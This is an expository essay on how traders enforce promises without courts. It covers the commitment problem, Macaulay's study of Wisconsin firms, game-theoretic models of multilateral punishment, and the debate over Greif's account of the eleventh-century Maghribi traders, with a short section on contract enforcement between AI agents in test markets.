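# Private ordering: how traders keep promises without courts

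## What private ordering is and what problem it solves

In private ordering, traders make and enforce their own rules instead of relying on the state to do it. They hold one another to their promises through reputation, by refusing to deal with people who cheat and, where they have formed a group, by expelling them. Some of the merchants and brokers who traded this way had no court to turn to, while others had one but chose not to use it.

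A sale on credit shows the problem that private ordering solves. Suppose a steer is worth 800 dollars to a farmer and 1,200 to a butcher, who can sell the meat for that much. They agree that the butcher will take the steer now and pay 1,000 dollars in thirty days. If he pays, each gains 200 dollars. But by the thirtieth day the butcher has sold the meat, and if nothing bad would happen to him for not paying, his best move is to keep all 1,200 dollars. The farmer, who would then have lost an animal worth 800 dollars, can foresee this, so he keeps the steer. Even an honest butcher loses the sale unless he can show the farmer that he will pay.

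This is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot assure the other that it will perform later. In *The fundamental problem of exchange*, the economic historian Greif (2000) finds this problem wherever people trade, because some time always passes between giving something and getting something back. He models it as a two-move game. The first player decides whether to start the exchange, and if he does not, both get 0. If he does, the second player can cooperate, which splits a total gain of γ into γ − W for the first player and W for himself, or renege, which gives him α and leaves the first player with δ. Because α is larger than W, the second player would renege. The first player foresees this and never starts the exchange, because δ is below zero. In the sale of the steer, γ is 400, W is 200, α is 1,200 and δ is −800.

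Often both sides can cheat. In *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity*, the economist Dixit (2009) repeats an example that a Sicilian cattle rancher gave the sociologist Diego Gambetta. The butcher knows the rancher wants to pass off a poor animal, and the rancher knows the butcher wants to get out of paying, so both pay a commission to a mafioso called Peppe, who makes them agree. Thomas Hobbes described the problem in 1651, writing that "He that performeth first, has no assurance the other will performe after". He thought only a power over both parties, with enough force to compel performance, could provide that assurance.

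### Who can punish a cheat

Hobbes's answer leaves out a good deal. Anything that attaches a large enough loss to reneging will do, whoever imposes it. The legal scholar Ellickson, in *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, sorts the possible enforcers into the actor himself, the person he has harmed, diffuse social forces, organisations and governments. Applied to the butcher, the list looks like this:

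| Enforcer | What the butcher risks if he does not pay | What the threat depends on |
|---|---|---|
| His own conscience | Guilt or shame | He believes that one pays one's debts |
| The farmer alone (bilateral punishment) | This farmer's future sales | The two expect to trade again |
| Other farmers (multilateral punishment) | Most or all of his suppliers | They learn who cheated and refuse to sell to him |
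| A trade group's panel (private tribunal) | A fine or expulsion | Membership is worth more to him than the debt |
| The state | A judgment and the seizure of his goods | The farmer can prove his case and afford to bring it |

Of these, conscience takes the least effort, because nobody has to watch. People also learn it. Dixit cites experiments in which very young children divide money selfishly and older ones divide it more fairly. But the farmer cannot see another person's conscience, and selfish people who live among honest ones do better than their neighbours unless somebody punishes them.

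Under bilateral punishment, only the cheated party stops dealing with the cheater. The cheater loses only the future trade between the two of them, which is a lot for a butcher who buys every week but nothing for one who is passing through. Under multilateral punishment, all or most members of a group stop dealing with someone who cheated any one of them, so even an occasional buyer has something to lose. But Dixit points out that members must know who cheated, not only that somebody did, and that a farmer who turns the butcher away gives up a profitable sale because of a wrong done to someone else. Each member would rather leave the punishing to the others. A group can threaten to punish those who fail to punish, but carrying out that threat is harder than making it. Princeton University's honour code obliges students to report cheating in examinations and treats silence as a violation,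 yet in surveys more than 60 per cent of respondents said they would not turn in a friend.

A private tribunal is a panel run by a trade group that hears members' disputes and issues rulings the group enforces. It can settle who was at fault, which gossip does badly. Ellickson illustrates an organisation's power with the case of the Uruguayan footballer Luis Suárez, who bit an opponent at the 2014 World Cup in Brazil. Two days later FIFA fined him 100,000 Swiss francs, banned him from its matches for four months and barred him from nine national team matches. Brazil's prosecutors took no action, and the bitten player did not sue.

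Unlike the rest, the state can use force against people who belong to no group. Dixit explains the division of labour with an argument by the economist Shuhe Li. Courts and police are expensive to set up, but once they exist, one more pair of strangers can use them at little extra cost. Personal relationships take almost no effort to start, but each stranger a trader adds to his circle takes more effort than the last. If Li is right, private ordering should do well in small circles and lose its advantage over courts as trade spreads. Hired enforcers such as Peppe can also serve strangers, but a man with the power to protect his clients can also extort from them.

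Greif judges any such arrangement by asking what sanction follows a breach, who applies it, how they learn of the breach, why they bother to apply the sanction, and why the offender does not run away. The last answer depends on the exit cost, which is what a person loses by leaving a group or abandoning an identity and starting again elsewhere.

### Macaulay's manufacturers

Modern research on these questions began when Macaulay, a law teacher, asked manufacturers what they did with their contracts. His *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) drew on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. He defined "contract" as careful planning for what might go wrong, together with the use or threat of legal sanctions, and he found little of either in many exchanges.

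Buyers and sellers regularly sent each other printed forms whose small print conflicted, and filed them unread. One maker of packaging checked its orders for a few days in each of four years. It had failed to agree on terms, or to form a binding contract, in 75 per cent of them in 1953 and 59.5 per cent in 1956. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellation expected to be able to cancel an order by paying the seller's major expenses, although the law would have made them liable for the seller's lost profit too. When problems arose, buyers and sellers telephoned each other. One purchasing agent told Macaulay, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business."

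Lawsuits were rare. Five of 12 purchasing agents and two of ten sales managers had been in a contract dispute in which lawyers negotiated for both sides, and none had been through a trial. A law firm with more than 40 lawyers and a large commercial practice handled about six contract trials a year. Macaulay also cited federal court statistics for 1961, when private contracts accounted for 2,779 of the 58,293 civil actions filed in the district courts, just under 5 per cent.

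Macaulay's explanation covers most of the enforcers in the table. Businessmen believed that one should not go back on a deal. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for five to 25 years, and a buyer could hold back payment or take the next order elsewhere. Purchasing agents also talked to one another at association meetings and in country clubs, and credit-rating firms passed on the names of slow payers. The explanation also fits the disputes that did go to court. Macaulay thought that the most common business contract cases in the appeal courts involved dealers whose franchises a manufacturer had cancelled. These dealers had lost their investment and had no future business with the manufacturer to protect, so they had little reason not to sue.

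Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, describes Macaulay's article as the foundation of modern work on relational contracting, the study of deals that rest on a continuing relationship. Its evidence is weaker than that reputation suggests. Macaulay warned that sampling bias might have caused considerable error, because his sample included no makers of food, textiles, scientific instruments or petroleum products. The firms he studied mostly sold goods that buyers could test on delivery, which prevents many disputes. The sociologist William Evan, in a comment printed with the article, asked how common the habits Macaulay described were and under what conditions they held, and thought Macaulay had given too little weight to power. The objection about power has some force, because by Macaulay's own account car manufacturers drafted their agreements so that parts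 suppliers had few or no legal rights. A supplier in that position may stay out of court for reasons unrelated to trust.

### Three claims about courts

A trader who never sues may have had no court to go to, may have had one and managed without it, or may have settled because both sides knew he could sue, as when a butcher pays a farmer to avoid being taken to court. Writers on private ordering often fail to separate these explanations, which have very different consequences. People without courts can copy a method that worked without any help from courts, but a method that relied on traders knowing they could sue may fail there.

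In some cases, courts are clearly absent. Gulati and Weidemaier, in *Commerce Without Law*, describe a period when nobody could sue a foreign government in a national court, yet lawyers still wrote long, detailed loan contracts for governments to sign. The other two claims are harder to tell apart. Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, distinguishes them by asking whose force ultimately backs the promise. The state's force backs promises made in the shadow of the law, where courts influence people who could use them but never do. Richman puts ordinary commercial arbitration there, because a court will enforce the arbitrator's award. In what he calls "order without law", a phrase he takes from Ellickson, shunning or violence replaces the state's force. He argues that trade groups that enforce their rulings by boycott belong in this class, even when their panels look like arbitration.

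Richman places Macaulay's businessmen in the shadow of the law, and some of Macaulay's evidence supports this. Macaulay noticed that legal rights could influence a negotiation even when nobody mentioned them, because demanding what both sides concede is a right differs from begging for a favour. One sales manager's firm negotiated its contracts carefully, partly because a customer had sued a competitor for more than half a million dollars. Other evidence in the study points the other way. Seven people told Macaulay that their firms regularly agreed to supply or buy whatever quantity the buyer turned out to need, though Wisconsin courts probably would not have enforced such contracts. None of them thought this made any difference, including three company lawyers who knew the law. It seems the same firm could rely on the law for one deal and do without it for the next.

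The number of lawsuits doesn't show how much traders depend on courts, because there may be few cases either when everyone fears the court or when nobody needs it. Greif compares institutions that enforce contracts to armies in peacetime, which are judged by how little they have to be used. Better evidence comes from what traders did when they knew a court would not help them, as in the Wisconsin supply deals. Scholars remain divided on the historical cases. Greif, Lisa Bernstein, Ellickson and Edward Stringham stress how much traders achieved privately, while Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie stress the role of courts.

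### Deals between AI agents

The dispute now matters in practice because software has begun to make deals like the farmer's and the butcher's. An AI agent is an AI system that acts, and may trade, on someone's behalf with little supervision. *Diagon* (2026) describes a test market in which such agents post tasks, submit sealed bids, do the work and pay one another. Every payment goes into a record that later bidders can consult.

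It is uncertain whether a record of that kind can discipline an AI agent. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats promises between AI agents as "cheap talk", words that bind nobody, because people can start and end these agents at will, so the agents may have no stable reputation to lose. The butcher in the example has a shop and is known in the town, but an AI agent may lack a persistent identity, meaning a name or mark that stays attached to its past conduct and that it cannot easily replace. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies the economics of reputation in markets where persistent identity is missing.

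Courts may be less help with AI agents than they were in Wisconsin. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that nobody can sue an AI agent or compel it to testify, and that the only penalty it faces for breach of contract is termination. The paper proposes a blockchain system, and the case for that system is stronger if courts are inadequate. Its argument also covers only the agent. A court may still be able to reach the person or company behind the agent, if the cheated side can find out who that is. Under the proposal, a program holds the buyer's money and releases it once the seller submits cryptographic proof that the work is complete. This suits a computation, because a machine can check the result. Such proof is much harder to get for a market analysis or a piece of legal drafting, where the quality is open to argument, so buyer and seller are left with the same doubts the rancher had about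 the butcher.

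## When group punishment makes honesty pay

A trader tempted to cheat compares what he gains today with the trade he will lose later. Suppose he makes one deal in each period and earns g from every honest one. Cheating brings him an extra gain T, once. Afterwards a share q of the partners he would have met refuse to deal with him, so he loses q × g in each later period. Those losses lie in the future, and the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a gain one period from now is worth today. The next period's loss therefore counts as q × g × d, the one after that as q × g × d², and so on. Because d + d² + d³ + … adds up to d/(1 − d), honesty pays if

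T ≤ q × g × d/(1 − d).

Suppose honest trade is worth 10 per period, cheating brings an extra gain of 30, and the discount factor d is 0.9. Then d/(1 − d) is 9, and a trader loses 90 if everybody refuses to deal with him forever. He stays honest if at least a third of his future partners would refuse him after he cheats, because a third of 90 is 30. The butcher who buys steers on credit faces a stronger temptation. He earns 200 dollars from a purchase and can gain another 1,000 by not paying. With one purchase per period and the same discount factor, at least five-ninths of his suppliers would have to be willing to refuse him to keep him honest.

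Under bilateral punishment, group size matters because it changes q. Only the victim refuses to trade with the cheater, and in a group of N traders who meet at random, the victim is one of N − 1 possible partners. This makes q equal to 1/(N − 1), which is at least a third only in groups of up to four. In a group of 100, the cheater loses about 0.9 when the victim refuses, and that would deter him only if d rose to about 0.997. If everyone refuses, q is 1 and he loses 90 whatever the size of the group. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, makes the same point about repeated games in general: where every player sees everything, cooperation requires no more patience in a large group than in a small one. He also finds it hard to imagine a large community where this condition holds.

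Exclusion need not be permanent to deter cheating. The cheater gained 30, and total exclusion costs him 9 in the first period, 8.1 in the second and 7.29 in the third, or 24.39 in all. A fourth period raises the loss to 30.95, so exclusion must last at least four periods. News of the cheating can also travel slowly. If everyone eventually refuses to trade with him for good, they can start as much as ten periods late and still cost him 31. Patience matters more, because if d is below 0.75, even immediate and permanent exclusion costs him less than he gained.

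These figures are for a trader who cheats once and then deals honestly with whoever will still trade with him. If he plans to cheat again, some of the people who hear of his next offence will already be refusing him, so he will lose fewer partners over it. A third of his partners may then be too few to deter him.

### Punishment by contagion

In the cases so far, traders who refused to deal with a cheater knew who the cheater was. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori 1992) showed that a community can sometimes keep its members honest even when each member knows only what has happened to himself. Kandori's model is the standard starting point for the theory of community enforcement, a form of private ordering in which group members who were not harmed also punish the cheater.

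Pei (2023) explains how this works in *Lecture 16*. In each period, traders meet in random pairs without learning each other's names, and each decides whether to deal honestly or cheat. With the numbers used above, two honest traders earn 10 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets 40, and the partner loses some amount L. If both cheat, both get nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each trader does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. Everyone starts out honest, but after a deal in which either trader cheats, both cheat every later partner.

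Suppose one trader cheats his partner, who then starts cheating too. In the next period the two of them can turn two more traders into cheaters, and the period after that there may be eight in all. Eventually the first cheater keeps meeting people who cheat him, although none of them knows that he started it. A trader who is patient enough will stay honest to avoid this.

Contagion takes time, though. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trader in a group of 100 who cheats everyone he meets collects 40 in the first period and, in today's value, about 36 in the second and 31 in the third. That total of 107 exceeds the 100 that a lifetime of honest trade is worth, so contagion fails to deter him. It could deter more patient traders. The number of cheaters at first grows exponentially, as Wolitzky explains, so the patience traders need depends on the logarithm of the group's size, which rises slowly.

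A harder problem is that victims may be unwilling to punish. A trader who is cheated in the first period can infer that almost everybody else is still honest. If she starts cheating, she spreads the contagion that will later ruin her own trade, so she may prefer to stay honest. But if victims hold back, the threat meant to deter cheating disappears. Kandori's solution works when L, the loss from being honest with a cheater, is so large that she can't risk honesty with a partner who may cheat. Pei points out that L has to become implausibly large as the group grows.

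The scheme is also fragile. One trader who cheats by mistake sets off the same chain as a deliberate cheater, and nothing ever stops it. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes Kandori as writing that "innocent players will necessarily be punished". He suspected that this fragility was why such norms are rarely seen.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, fixed much of this by adding an amnesty. At the end of each period, all traders see the result of a public lottery, and with some fixed probability everyone returns to honest dealing. A likelier amnesty makes the punishment milder. The punishment has to be severe enough to deter the first act of cheating but mild enough that a victim has no reason to hold back from cheating in turn. Ellison could satisfy both requirements because an additional cheater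 does less harm when there are already more cheaters. He set the probability of amnesty so that a trader in a wholly honest group is indifferent between cheating and honesty. A victim knows that cheating has already begun to spread, so staying honest would prevent less harm than before, and she prefers to cheat.

If traders are patient enough, this works for any L, even without a lottery. The group can instead treat periods 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, periods 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and so forth, so that a breakdown in one game doesn't affect the others. With amnesties, an outbreak of cheating ends after a while, so occasional mistakes do little harm.

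Ellison's repair handles mistakes, but he conceded that a single "crazy" trader who always cheats would defeat it. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no cleverer scheme would do better in a large anonymous group. If each member has some fixed chance, however small, of being a habitual cheater, honest trade all but disappears as the group grows, however patient the other members are. This happens because an ordinary trader can imitate a habitual cheater. He refrains only if one more cheater would noticeably reduce the honesty he meets with, and one more makes hardly any difference in a large group with an unknown number of cheaters. When the gains from trade rise steadily with group size, the best size is on the order of one divided by the chance that a member is a habitual cheater. If that chance is one in 50, groups should have some tens of members.

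Being able to recognise one another helps traders surprisingly little. Wolitzky reports that when some traders are habitual cheaters, a group that shares no news can stay honest only if each pair of traders meets often, in which case bilateral punishment would have been enough. Each trader learns about only one partner per period, so by the time he has learned about everyone, the punishment comes too late to deter cheating.

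Sharing news changes this. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, partners exchange blacklists before they trade, and each then cheats only the people on his list. In a group of 10,000 without blacklists, 1 − d can be at most on the order of 1/10,000. With blacklists, it only has to be small compared with one over the natural logarithm of 10,000, or about 1/9. Blacklists also spare innocent traders, whom contagion punishes along with everyone else.

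However, someone has to add names to the list, and a victim may have reasons to keep quiet. Wolitzky describes work by the economists Nageeb Ali and David Miller, who found that temporary exclusion, unlike permanent exclusion, can make truthful reporting worthwhile. A group that relies on its members' reports may therefore do better with a short exclusion, provided it lasts at least the four periods needed to deter cheating in the example.

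### Distance and the cost of courts

*Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit 2003) models traders who are separated in geographic, economic or social space. Distant partners offer larger gains because they have what a trader's neighbours lack, but traders meet their neighbours more often, and news of cheating mostly stays near where it happened. As a result, honesty is self-enforcing only between traders who are close enough to each other.

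The honesty condition shows why. Suppose a distant deal offers twice the temptation, 60 instead of 30. Two-thirds of the cheater's future partners would now have to refuse him to deter him. But most of those partners live near him and far from the victim, so fewer of them hear that he cheated than if he had cheated a neighbour.

Dixit found that traders are all honest with one another only when their world is small enough. When it grows beyond that size, the extent of honest trade is likely to shrink. Honesty can weaken even where it used to hold, because each trader does more of his business with people who will never learn how he treated someone else.

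Official enforcement costs money, so it is not always worthwhile. Suppose a court makes every deal honest but costs 2 per deal, which leaves 8 of the 10. In a village where all deals are already honest, the court would only waste money. It becomes worth having once more than a fifth of the deals would otherwise fail. This matches Dixit's result that costly external enforcement is useful only in a large enough world. He adds that even there, the net payoff may be no higher than in a small community that governs itself. In the example, traders with a court keep 8 from a deal where the villagers kept 10, so they come out ahead only if trading over longer distances brings in more than the court costs.

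Courts also need people willing to enforce their rulings. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a community with a specialised enforcer who benefits from its members' efforts, as an official benefits from taxes. If all cooperation ended as soon as anybody cheated, the enforcer would have no reason to punish, because there would be nothing left to protect. According to Wolitzky's summary, when punishment is effective, it works better for the enforcer to punish the offender while the other members carry on as before. The members withhold their efforts only if the enforcer fails to act, so their collective threat is directed at the enforcer instead of the cheater.

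Traders can also try to reduce the social distance between them. *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* treats this distance as something people choose, using trade between groups in precolonial Africa as a case. Strangers send signals before they trade, which can make widespread exchange self-enforcing even where multilateral punishment has broken down. Because these signals screen partners in advance, they depend much less on how far news of past offences spreads.

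### Why bystanders would punish

In the example, a bystander who refuses to trade with a cheater gives up a deal worth 10 if he finds no other partner that period.

A trader sometimes loses nothing by refusing to deal with a cheat. In *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, Posner and Rasmusen distinguish informational sanctions from sanctions that burden the people who impose them. People who learn that a man cheated may avoid him for their own safety, because he seems likely to cheat again. In Greif's model of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, employers also have a selfish reason not to hire an overseas agent with a bad record, because they would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

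Where refusing to deal with an outcast means giving up profit, a group can make a member's own reputation depend on refusing. Wolitzky describes models in which each person has either good or bad standing. Members keep their good standing by being honest with those who have it and punishing those who don't. In the example, a bystander who deals with an outcast earns 10 but becomes an outcast himself. He would lose 90 from total exclusion, so he refuses if at least a ninth of his future partners would find out and act on it. The same rule covers people who fail to punish those who failed to punish, so the group doesn't need a separate rule for them.

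Punishing cheaters by cheating them requires more information than refusing to trade with them. If a record shows only what a person did, other traders cannot tell whether he cheated an honest partner or punished a known cheater. Wolitzky reports that in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, records of this sort cannot reliably support any honest trade. They need to include what the other side did as well. Boycotts largely avoid this problem because nobody is tempted to turn away a partner he expects to be honest.

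People may also punish because they are angry. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, found in an experiment that some bystanders punished out of indignation, though perhaps fewer than earlier studies suggested. In any case, people may not have to punish very often. Kimbrough and Rubin (2015), in *Sustaining Group Reputation*, divided subjects into groups and had them play a trust game, in which one player can give money to another, the money grows, and the receiver decides how much to return. Partners changed at random, and players learned only which group their partner belonged to. In some sessions, players could punish members of their own group, and the threat alone was enough to discourage bad behaviour.

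### Agreeing on what counts as cheating

A boycott also requires its members to agree that an offence took place. Wolitzky describes a model by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast in which one seller repeatedly serves two buyers and sometimes has a chance to short-change them. Suppose he earns 10 per period, half of it from each buyer, and gains 60 by short-changing one of them. If only the cheated buyer leaves, he loses 45 in future earnings and still comes out ahead, but he loses 90 if both leave, so only a joint boycott deters him.

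Each buyer has some evidence about how the seller treated her, but the two cannot talk to each other. The buyer he treated well therefore doesn't know when to join a boycott, and the seller can cheat them one after the other. Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that classifies conduct. Both buyers report to it, it issues a public ruling, and both boycott the seller if the ruling goes against him. If the rulings are accurate enough, the boycott enforces them and the institution needs no police. The judges in Milgrom, North and Weingast's model of medieval fairs played a similar role.

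The ruling matters even if both buyers know all the facts. One may think slightly damp grain is fraud, while the other thinks it is normal in a wet year. If the first boycotts alone, she loses a supplier and deters nobody. A common standard lets each predict what the other will do. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the need for such predictions explains several features of law, including that its rules are general and apply regardless of who the parties are.

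Even with an agreed standard, a bad result may come from bad luck. Hajikhameneh and Rubin (2019), in *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement*, tested this in a laboratory with a modified trust game. Principals decided whether to trust agents, as a merchant decides whether to send goods to someone in another port. They could jointly punish an agent by giving him a bad reputation. The experimenters added uncertainty, so a principal who did badly could not be sure whether the agent had cheated or been unlucky.

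Hajikhameneh and Rubin found that a modest amount of uncertainty raised overall welfare, even though uncertainty protects cheaters and damages honest agents' reputations. Principals became more willing to trust agents with bad reputations, so they made exchanges they would otherwise have refused.

An example with invented numbers shows why that can be sensible. Suppose that 70 per cent of agents are honest, that one honest venture in five fails through bad luck, and that every cheated principal reports a failure. Out of 100 ventures, 14 fail through bad luck and 30 end in cheating, so nearly a third of the agents with a bad mark did nothing wrong. Without bad luck, a bad mark would prove that the agent had cheated. The result resembles Ellison's amnesty in that the group gains by forgiving some apparent offences. It holds for modest uncertainty, but with enough uncertainty a bad reputation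 would carry no information.

### What a group needs

All of these punishments work only if the cheater cannot shed his reputation. If he can leave and come back under a new name, he can never be worse off than a newcomer, however thoroughly the group shuns his old name. Wolitzky describes a remedy from the researchers Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, in which newcomers trade on bad terms at first, so a cheater loses by starting again. In the example, a newcomer who earned nothing for four periods would lose as much as a cheater whom everyone excluded for four periods, which is just enough to deter cheating. The drawback is that honest newcomers have to accept the same bad terms.

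A group can meet every condition that the theory yields and still fail to be honest. If all its members expect to be cheated, each does best by cheating too, and the models do not explain how a group gets from that state to the better one. With honest trade worth 10 per period, an extra gain from cheating of 30 and a discount factor of 0.9, the conditions are these:

| Condition | What it requires in the example |
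|---|---|
| Shared news | At least a third of the cheater's future partners learn what he did |
| A shared definition of cheating | At least a third of his future partners both hear of the act and regard it as cheating |
| Persistent identity | His record stays with him for at least four periods, if everyone refuses him |
| Exit costs | Leaving and starting again costs him at least 30 |
| Patience | The discount factor is at least 0.75, even if everyone refuses him for ever |
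| A motive to punish | A bystander who could earn 10 by dealing with the cheater expects to lose more than that if he does |

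## Maghribi traders in the eleventh century

Economists' usual example of a real group that met these conditions is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim west (Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt). Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, a review of a book by Greif, traces them to Jewish traders who left Baghdad in the tenth century as conditions there worsened. By the eleventh century they were trading from Spain to Constantinople.

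Greif argues that the Maghribi traders kept one another honest over long distances by multilateral punishment, because courts could do little for them. The World Bank opened its *World Development Report* for 2002 with his account, as a lesson for developing countries. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) rejects this account and argues that the traders relied on courts and ordinary business friendships, and that the multilateral punishment Greif describes never existed.

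Most of the evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom belonging to a synagogue in Fustat, now Old Cairo. Jews used such rooms to store discarded writings that might contain the name of God, but this one also held business letters, accounts, contracts and court records. The traders usually wrote in Arabic with Hebrew characters. The historian S. D. Goitein estimated that the room held about 1,200 more or less complete business letters from the eleventh to thirteenth centuries, and that Maghribi traders wrote about 90 per cent of the eleventh-century business letters. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 letters and other documents, nearly all from the eleventh century.

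A merchant in Fustat who wanted to sell flax in Palermo could sail with it, which took months and put his life at risk, or send it to an overseas agent, who handled merchants' goods in another port. The agent unloaded the ship, paid customs and bribes, stored the goods, and decided when to sell, to whom and at what price. If he sold the flax for 100 dinars, he could report 80 and keep the rest, and a merchant 1,000 miles away would struggle to prove it.

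Maghribi traders often worked for one another without wages. Harvard Law School's *HLS Private Law Workshop; Lisa Bernstein, Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (Again)* (2017) explains that under this arrangement, called a *suhba*, one service created a duty to return another of equal value. If a friend travelled abroad to sell a merchant's flax, the merchant might repay him by introducing him to important merchants.

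### What Greif found in the letters

Greif's early studies drew on 175 documents, in which he counted 330 named traders. Fewer than 12 per cent of the agency relations he found were between relatives, so family loyalty can explain only a small part of the trust. Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents contain an allegation of misconduct. This figure could be low because punishment deterred cheating, or because merchants failed to notice when their overseas agents cheated.

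A few letters show what happened when someone did complain. In 1055 Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote bitterly to another trader, Hayyim ben Ammar, about people who accused him of taking a Maghribi's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using Abun as an agent until he compensated the victim.

The other trader, Samhun ben Da'ud of Qayrawan in Tunisia, had asked a business associate in Fustat to pay two of his creditors there. The associate, who thought Samhun owed him profits, did not pay the creditors. They sent angry letters to Qayrawan, and Samhun complained that the letters had reached everyone and that "my honor has been disgraced".

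To judge whether an overseas agent deserved punishment, merchants also needed a view of what he should have done. A merchant writing instructions could not foresee a collapse in prices or a ship that never arrived, and an agent who wrote home for advice might wait months for a reply. Greif argues that customary rules, which he calls merchants' law, set out how an honest trader would act where an agent's instructions gave no guidance. Custom also covered dealings between merchants. Edwards and Ogilvie mention Hayyim ben Emmanuel of Mahdiyya, in Tunisia, who was rumoured to have traded in other merchants' territory. Gil describes this as a grave offence at the time. Hayyim denied it and said that his accusers wanted to drive him out of the city.

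Greif calls the group a coalition. Its members hire only other members as overseas agents and never hire anyone who has cheated a member. If the cheat sends out his own goods, other members may cheat him without harming their reputations. This last rule adds to the penalty because most Maghribis were both merchants and overseas agents, so a trader who stole from a consignment put his own consignments at risk.

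### Why a clean record is worth paying for

Greif's model shows why merchants must pay an agent with a bad record more to keep him honest. *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (Harbord 2006) restates the model in a form that is easy to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose there are 100 merchants and 200 agents, and each merchant can use one agent per period. An agent without a post earns an outside wage of 1. An agent with a post can earn his wage honestly or steal 5 and lose the post. The discount factor is 0.9. An agent who steals and never works for a merchant again gets 5 now and 1 in every later period. Those later wages are worth 9 today, so stealing is worth 14 in total. To keep an agent honest, his post must be worth at least that much. If honest agents kept their posts forever, a wage of 1.40 would be enough, because 1.40 in every period is worth 14.

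But merchants retire or change their routes, and even an honest agent then loses his post. Greif calls this forced separation. Suppose it ends one post in four each period, leaving 25 merchants looking for an agent and 125 agents out of work. An unemployed agent with a clean record then has a one in five chance of finding a post, so his prospects are worth 12.86. A known cheat has no chance, so his prospects are worth only 10, the value of earning the outside wage forever.

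An agent who has cheated loses less by stealing again than an agent with a clean record would, because even if he is honest from now on, the next forced separation will put him out of work for good. A merchant would have to pay him a wage of 2.30 to keep him honest, while 1.66 is enough for an agent with a clean record. Merchants therefore prefer agents with clean records, even though all agents in the model have the same character and respond to the same incentives.

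In general, if w is the outside wage, α the gain from stealing, d the discount factor, s the chance of forced separation and h the chance that an agent out of work finds a post, the lowest wage that keeps him honest is

w + (1 − d)(α − w)[1 + ds(1 − h)/(1 − d(1 − h))].

For a known cheat, h is 0. Without forced separation, s is also 0, so the last term disappears and both kinds of agent cost 1.40. Merchants would then punish a cheat only because they were indifferent about whom they hired, and Greif concedes that such a boycott would be a "knife-edge" result.

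The preference for a clean record also depends on what merchants expect of one another. A known cheat costs more to hire because other merchants will refuse him later. If everyone expected cheats to find work as easily as other people, a clean record would be worth nothing, and only the merchant he had cheated would have a reason to turn him away.

Under that bilateral punishment, an agent who steals joins the other 124 in the search for work with the same one chance in five. Losing his post then frightens him less, and a merchant has to pay more to keep him honest:

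| Agent, with one post in four ending each period | Lowest wage that keeps him honest |
|---|---|
| Clean record, multilateral punishment | 1.66 |
| Known cheat, multilateral punishment | 2.30 |
| Any agent, bilateral punishment | 2.84 |

These wages determine which ventures can go ahead. Suppose a merchant earns 1 without an agent, so he will hire an agent only if the venture's surplus covers the agent's wage and leaves the merchant at least 1. If everyone is extremely patient, the necessary wage under multilateral punishment is barely above the outside wage of 1, however often posts end, so a surplus of just over 2 is enough.

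With bilateral punishment, patience does not help in the same way, because a patient thief also looks forward to his next post. The necessary wage climbs with turnover. If a third of all posts end each period, it is 3. If every post ends after one period whatever the agent does, dismissal is no threat at all, and the merchant has to pay him the full 5 that he could have stolen. To be safe at every rate of turnover, a venture needs a surplus of 6. One with a surplus of 4 can always go ahead in the coalition, but under bilateral punishment it fails as soon as more than a third of posts end each period. (An agent can steal more than the surplus because he holds the merchant's capital as well.)

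### Who was left outside

The same calculations explain why Maghribis hired each other. An outsider who cheated a Maghribi lost one employer and could still work for everyone else, so a Maghribi had to pay him about the bilateral wage of 2.84 to keep him honest. An outside merchant hiring a Maghribi faced the same difficulty, because the other members would not punish an agent for cheating an outsider.

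Suppose a venture offers a surplus of 3 in a port where no member lives. With a member as agent, the merchant would need 2.66 to cover the wage and his own 1. With an outsider he needs 3.84, so he leaves the goods at home, although the outsider would have been better off with any wage above 1. Greif believes that the Maghribis actually gave up trade in this way. For example, they did not hire Jewish agents in Italy, although trade there promised good profits.

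Sons inherited their fathers' places in the group. In Greif's account, this also kept older traders honest. A trader who expected to make no more voyages might have been tempted to steal on his last one, but his son would have suffered for the theft.

Greif contrasted the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa, who began to register contracts and set up permanent courts in the twelfth century. He attributed the difference to culture, describing Maghribi beliefs as "collectivist" and Genoese beliefs as "individualistic", and argued that the Genoese system suited trade between strangers better in the long run. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that Italian, German and Dutch merchants also did business with relatives so they could put family pressure on defaulters. They also give a non-cultural explanation for the Maghribis' later decline. European fleets pushed Jewish and Muslim traders out of the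 western Mediterranean, and in the early thirteenth century an association of Muslim merchants obtained a legal monopoly over much of the trade.

### What a victim gains by dismissing the thief

Harbord found that the model explains why merchants would not hire a known cheat, but not why the victim would dismiss him. In the model, theft reveals nothing about an agent's character, so if nobody else saw it, the agent is as useful afterward as before. Since finding a replacement takes time and money, a merchant who thinks only of his own profit will keep the thief. Agents will foresee this, and they will all steal. The model avoids this problem if every merchant sees everything that every agent does. Harbord thinks the evidence supports only the weaker assumption that each merchant could watch his own agents closely, but not other merchants' agents.

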